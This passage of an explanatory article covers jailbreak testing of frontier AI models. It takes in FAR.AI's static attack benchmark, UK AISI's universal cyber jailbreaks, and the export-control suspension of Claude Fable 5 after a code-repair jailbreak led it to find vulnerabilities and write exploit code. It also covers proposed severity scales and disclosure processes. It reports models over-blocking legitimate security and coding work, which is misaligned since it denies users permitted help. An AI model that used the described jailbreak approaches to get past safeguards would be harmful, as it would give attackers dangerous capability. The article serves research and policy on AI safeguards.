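Nobody checked whether the dangerous answers were correct. Timm and colleagues argue that this matters little, because recent research suggests the jailbreak tax disappears as models improve. That overstates the finding of Zhu and colleagues, who still measured a large loss of performance on an agentic task. However, the difference between hundreds of jailbreaks and none is too large for the tax to explain.

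The zeros are harder to interpret because even if 0.3% of all combinations worked on Claude Fable 5, a random sample of 1,000 would miss every one of them about 5% of the time. With over 100 million combinations, 0.3% would be about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The expert's 500 failures make that many less plausible but don't rule out a smaller number.

All the attacks were also static, meaning the team wrote them in advance and didn't revise them in response to the model's answers. Because of the expense, the team left out methods that search against a particular target, such as GCG and Boundary Point Jailbreaking, but it acknowledges that these can work where static attacks stop making progress. FAR.AI therefore calls its test a minimal standard. Competitors already know how to fix the weaknesses it finds, and a model that passes may still be easy for somebody else to break.

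FAR.AI argues for a common standard because attackers can choose their target. If Claude refuses, they can try Grok. Public safety then depends less on the best-protected model than on the cheapest one to jailbreak that is capable enough for the attacker's purpose. The test covered only closed models, but FAR.AI used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write most of the harmful test requests. For some purposes, an attacker could presumably use a model like that instead of a commercial product.

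### Where government testers succeeded

FAR.AI also ran its 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6 Sol, and again found no universal jailbreak, but UK AISI found one. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts got forbidden answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. The jailbreak also worked in agentic settings with many turns. According to The Decoder, the institute was testing the safeguards meant for public use.

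UK AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a summary by the security vendor Penligent of the system card in which OpenAI describes the model's risks and safety tests. The institute found them in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. They worked during long agentic tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and did not seem to reduce the model's skill. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and took measures against them, but the institute expected that further testing would reveal similar ones.

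These findings are compatible with FAR.AI's zeros because the tests differed in several ways:

| | FAR.AI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Version of GPT-5.6 Sol | Public release, in mid-July | Before launch |
| Domain of the reported result | Five domains, including cyber | Cyber |
| Type of task | Chat, with at most a scripted follow-up | Included long agentic tasks |
| Method | Fixed attacks, the same for every model | Repeated rounds of testing on one model |

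FAR.AI tested the model after OpenAI had dealt with the jailbreaks the institute reported, which may account for some of the difference. The choice of method probably matters more, because FAR.AI needed identical attacks to compare companies fairly, whereas testers who want to break one product can learn from each refusal. Nasr and colleagues found the same difference between fixed test sets and adaptive attacks.

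OpenAI reports in the system card that it had used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent hours of computing, or about 80 years on a single A100 processor, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Human experts still found jailbreaks in every round, so either the automated search missed the kinds of attack they used or OpenAI's fixes didn't cover them.

OpenAI also argues that an attacker needs a chain of successful steps to cause severe harm, and it designs its safeguards to interrupt that chain at many points. This works well against jailbreaks that succeed only occasionally, but less well against the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, because those kept working through long tasks.

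The biosecurity group SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the model's results on BioTIER, a set of biology questions that range from harmless to high-risk. The model answered 99% of the safe questions but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models on this test refuse more than 90%. FAR.AI's attacks on the same model had produced no universal jailbreak in biology. SecureBio was measuring which questions OpenAI's safeguards block. An answer to a plain question isn't a jailbreak in the sense used here, but it may be just as informative.

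### Is the effort rising?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the time its experts needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. If the easier model had taken 15 minutes, for example, the harder one would have taken ten hours.

The institute says that the best-protected models now require longer and more sophisticated attacks, but only for certain categories of malicious request. Comparing two models can't establish a rate of improvement, and the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. Other published times for finding jailbreaks depend heavily on the domain. Testers working on weapons questions took an average of 27 hours to find each universal jailbreak of Anthropic's older classifiers, whereas UK AISI developed some of its cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol within hours. Cyber is probably harder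 to protect because much of the forbidden work resembles ordinary programming.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt, which may extend over several messages, gets past a newer model's safeguards. In November 2026, the figure for chemical weapons was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 12 tries on Gemini and 49 on GPT.

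Attempts aren't really independent, but iAfrica reports that the tracker found chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure. Gray Swan's numbers can't be compared with FAR.AI's either, because Gray Swan counts individual breaks, and a model could have a break rate of a few per cent without having any universal jailbreak.

None of these tests penalizes a model for refusing harmless questions. The comparison in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. It credits models for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. This matters for models like Claude Fable 5, which had no universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test but blocks many legitimate security questions by design.

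### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone, with what it called the strongest safeguards it had ever applied.

Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on both models. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), the order required Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own non-citizen staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends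 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

The reason was Amazon's report of the code-repair jailbreak. The jailbreak had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

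The controls were in force for 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, and Fable 5 was unavailable to the public for 19 days. Bove (2026) rounds this down to two weeks in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

### How serious was the finding?

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. When it gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-source Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had allowed only routine defensive work inside its safety margin and had revealed no ability unique to Mythos.

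Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-5.6* that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to fix some code. A model that can write secure code has to recognise insecure code, so a developer can't remove the offensive skill without removing the defensive one. He also thought that knowing about a weakness is only a small part of carrying out an attack.

The comparison with weaker models is strong evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were not dangerous, but weaker evidence about the technique that produced them. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and nearly all human experts, and Fable 5 has the same abilities behind its safeguards. A government would reasonably want to know whether the wording that extracted easy vulnerabilities would also extract difficult ones. After reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, Anthropic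 says it would not, but the company had a commercial interest in putting its product back on sale.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the Fable finding an alleged narrow jailbreak, and argue that limited jailbreaks can still be dangerous in high-risk domains. A single vulnerability in the right piece of software can be enough for an attack, whereas a single answer about chemistry is rarely enough to make a weapon.

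Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. This makes sense if the aim is to restrict access to Fable 5's additional abilities, but it may do little to stop people from finding those vulnerabilities.

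Anthropic reports that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the order restricted a model that was already unusually well protected. There was no agreed standard for how severe a jailbreak had to be before a government should act.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

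Anthropic responded by drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, runs from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds experts up |
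| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of target or attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different kinds of skill. A jailbreak that helps even expert hackers scores highly on capability gain, but it scores poorly on ease of weaponization if only someone very experienced with language models can get it to work.

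The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level:

capability gain + breadth + ease + discoverability → provisional level.

If capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors may not lower the provisional level, but they may raise it if they think the formula underestimates the danger, for example because no fix is likely soon or because the jailbreak can be combined with another one.

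Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in very widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. But if the technique found only this flaw, it would get no points for breadth, and its total score might understate the danger. The assessor could then raise the level, because the listed reasons for raising it include a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.

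If somebody used the same jailbreak today and the model found the same flaw as in 2021, the capability gain would be zero, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. The jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 even if the technique were public and worked at the first attempt.

If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the Fable 5 jailbreak would also score at or near zero for capability gain, because much weaker models could do the same. By that scale, the government would therefore have had little reason to intervene. That may well be right, but the company that proposed the scale is the one whose product the government had restricted.

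When assessors measure a jailbreak's capability gain against existing tools, one company's weak safeguards can make breaches of another company's model look less serious. Suppose Grok 4.5 could carry out some attack and a universal jailbreak for it cost $58. If assessors counted the jailbroken Grok as an available tool, a jailbreak that got the same help from Claude would score low for capability gain. That score would accurately reflect the extra danger to the public, since the attacker could have used Grok anyway. But it would be a poor measure of how well Claude is protected, and if everyone reasoned this way, companies would have little reason to fix their safeguards.

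### The industry's version

The Frontier Model Forum released its own first version in November 2026, also for cybersecurity, and invited comments until 21 December. Tom's Hardware likens it to CVSS, the system that security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. The Forum's version has four components, like the CJS, but scores each from 0 to 3.

The main difference is the role of capability gain. In the CJS draft, a jailbreak with a small but non-zero capability gain can still reach a high total if it is broad, easy to use and widely known. The Forum's version uses capability gain to set a floor and a ceiling for the overall rating. A popular trick that barely helps an attacker can't reach the top of the scale, and an obscure jailbreak that gives an attacker something very dangerous can't fall to the bottom. This should produce fewer odd results, but it puts more weight on the component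 that is hardest to judge. An assessor can count the tasks a technique works on, but needs an experiment or a subjective judgment to estimate how much it would speed up an expert hacker.

Kumari notes that the Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These developers have therefore helped write both scales that others may use to rate jailbreaks of their models. But they know more than anyone else about how jailbreaks work in practice, and a scale they had no part in might go unused. The greater risk to impartiality is in how assessors apply the scales, because a developer that receives a report usually decides for itself how serious the jailbreak is.

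Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this gives developers an incentive to play down the reports they receive, because they like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release. He says that companies dispute the severity of even its reports and set their own timetables for fixes. An organisation like his would presumably gain influence if outsiders judged severity more often, but the conflict of interest he describes is real.

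Some developers offer hardly any way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. They also developed the two models that FAR.AI jailbroke hundreds of times. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google says a reporting programme is the wrong tool because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

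They propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by a common standard, and notify every affected company at once. Software security has had a body of this kind, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the same process, though developers don't have to take part.

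Anthropic now lets anyone report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and publish the finding once they and Anthropic agree on timing. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI still require researchers to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a grade based on criteria they can't see. Neither severity scale covers those weapons yet.
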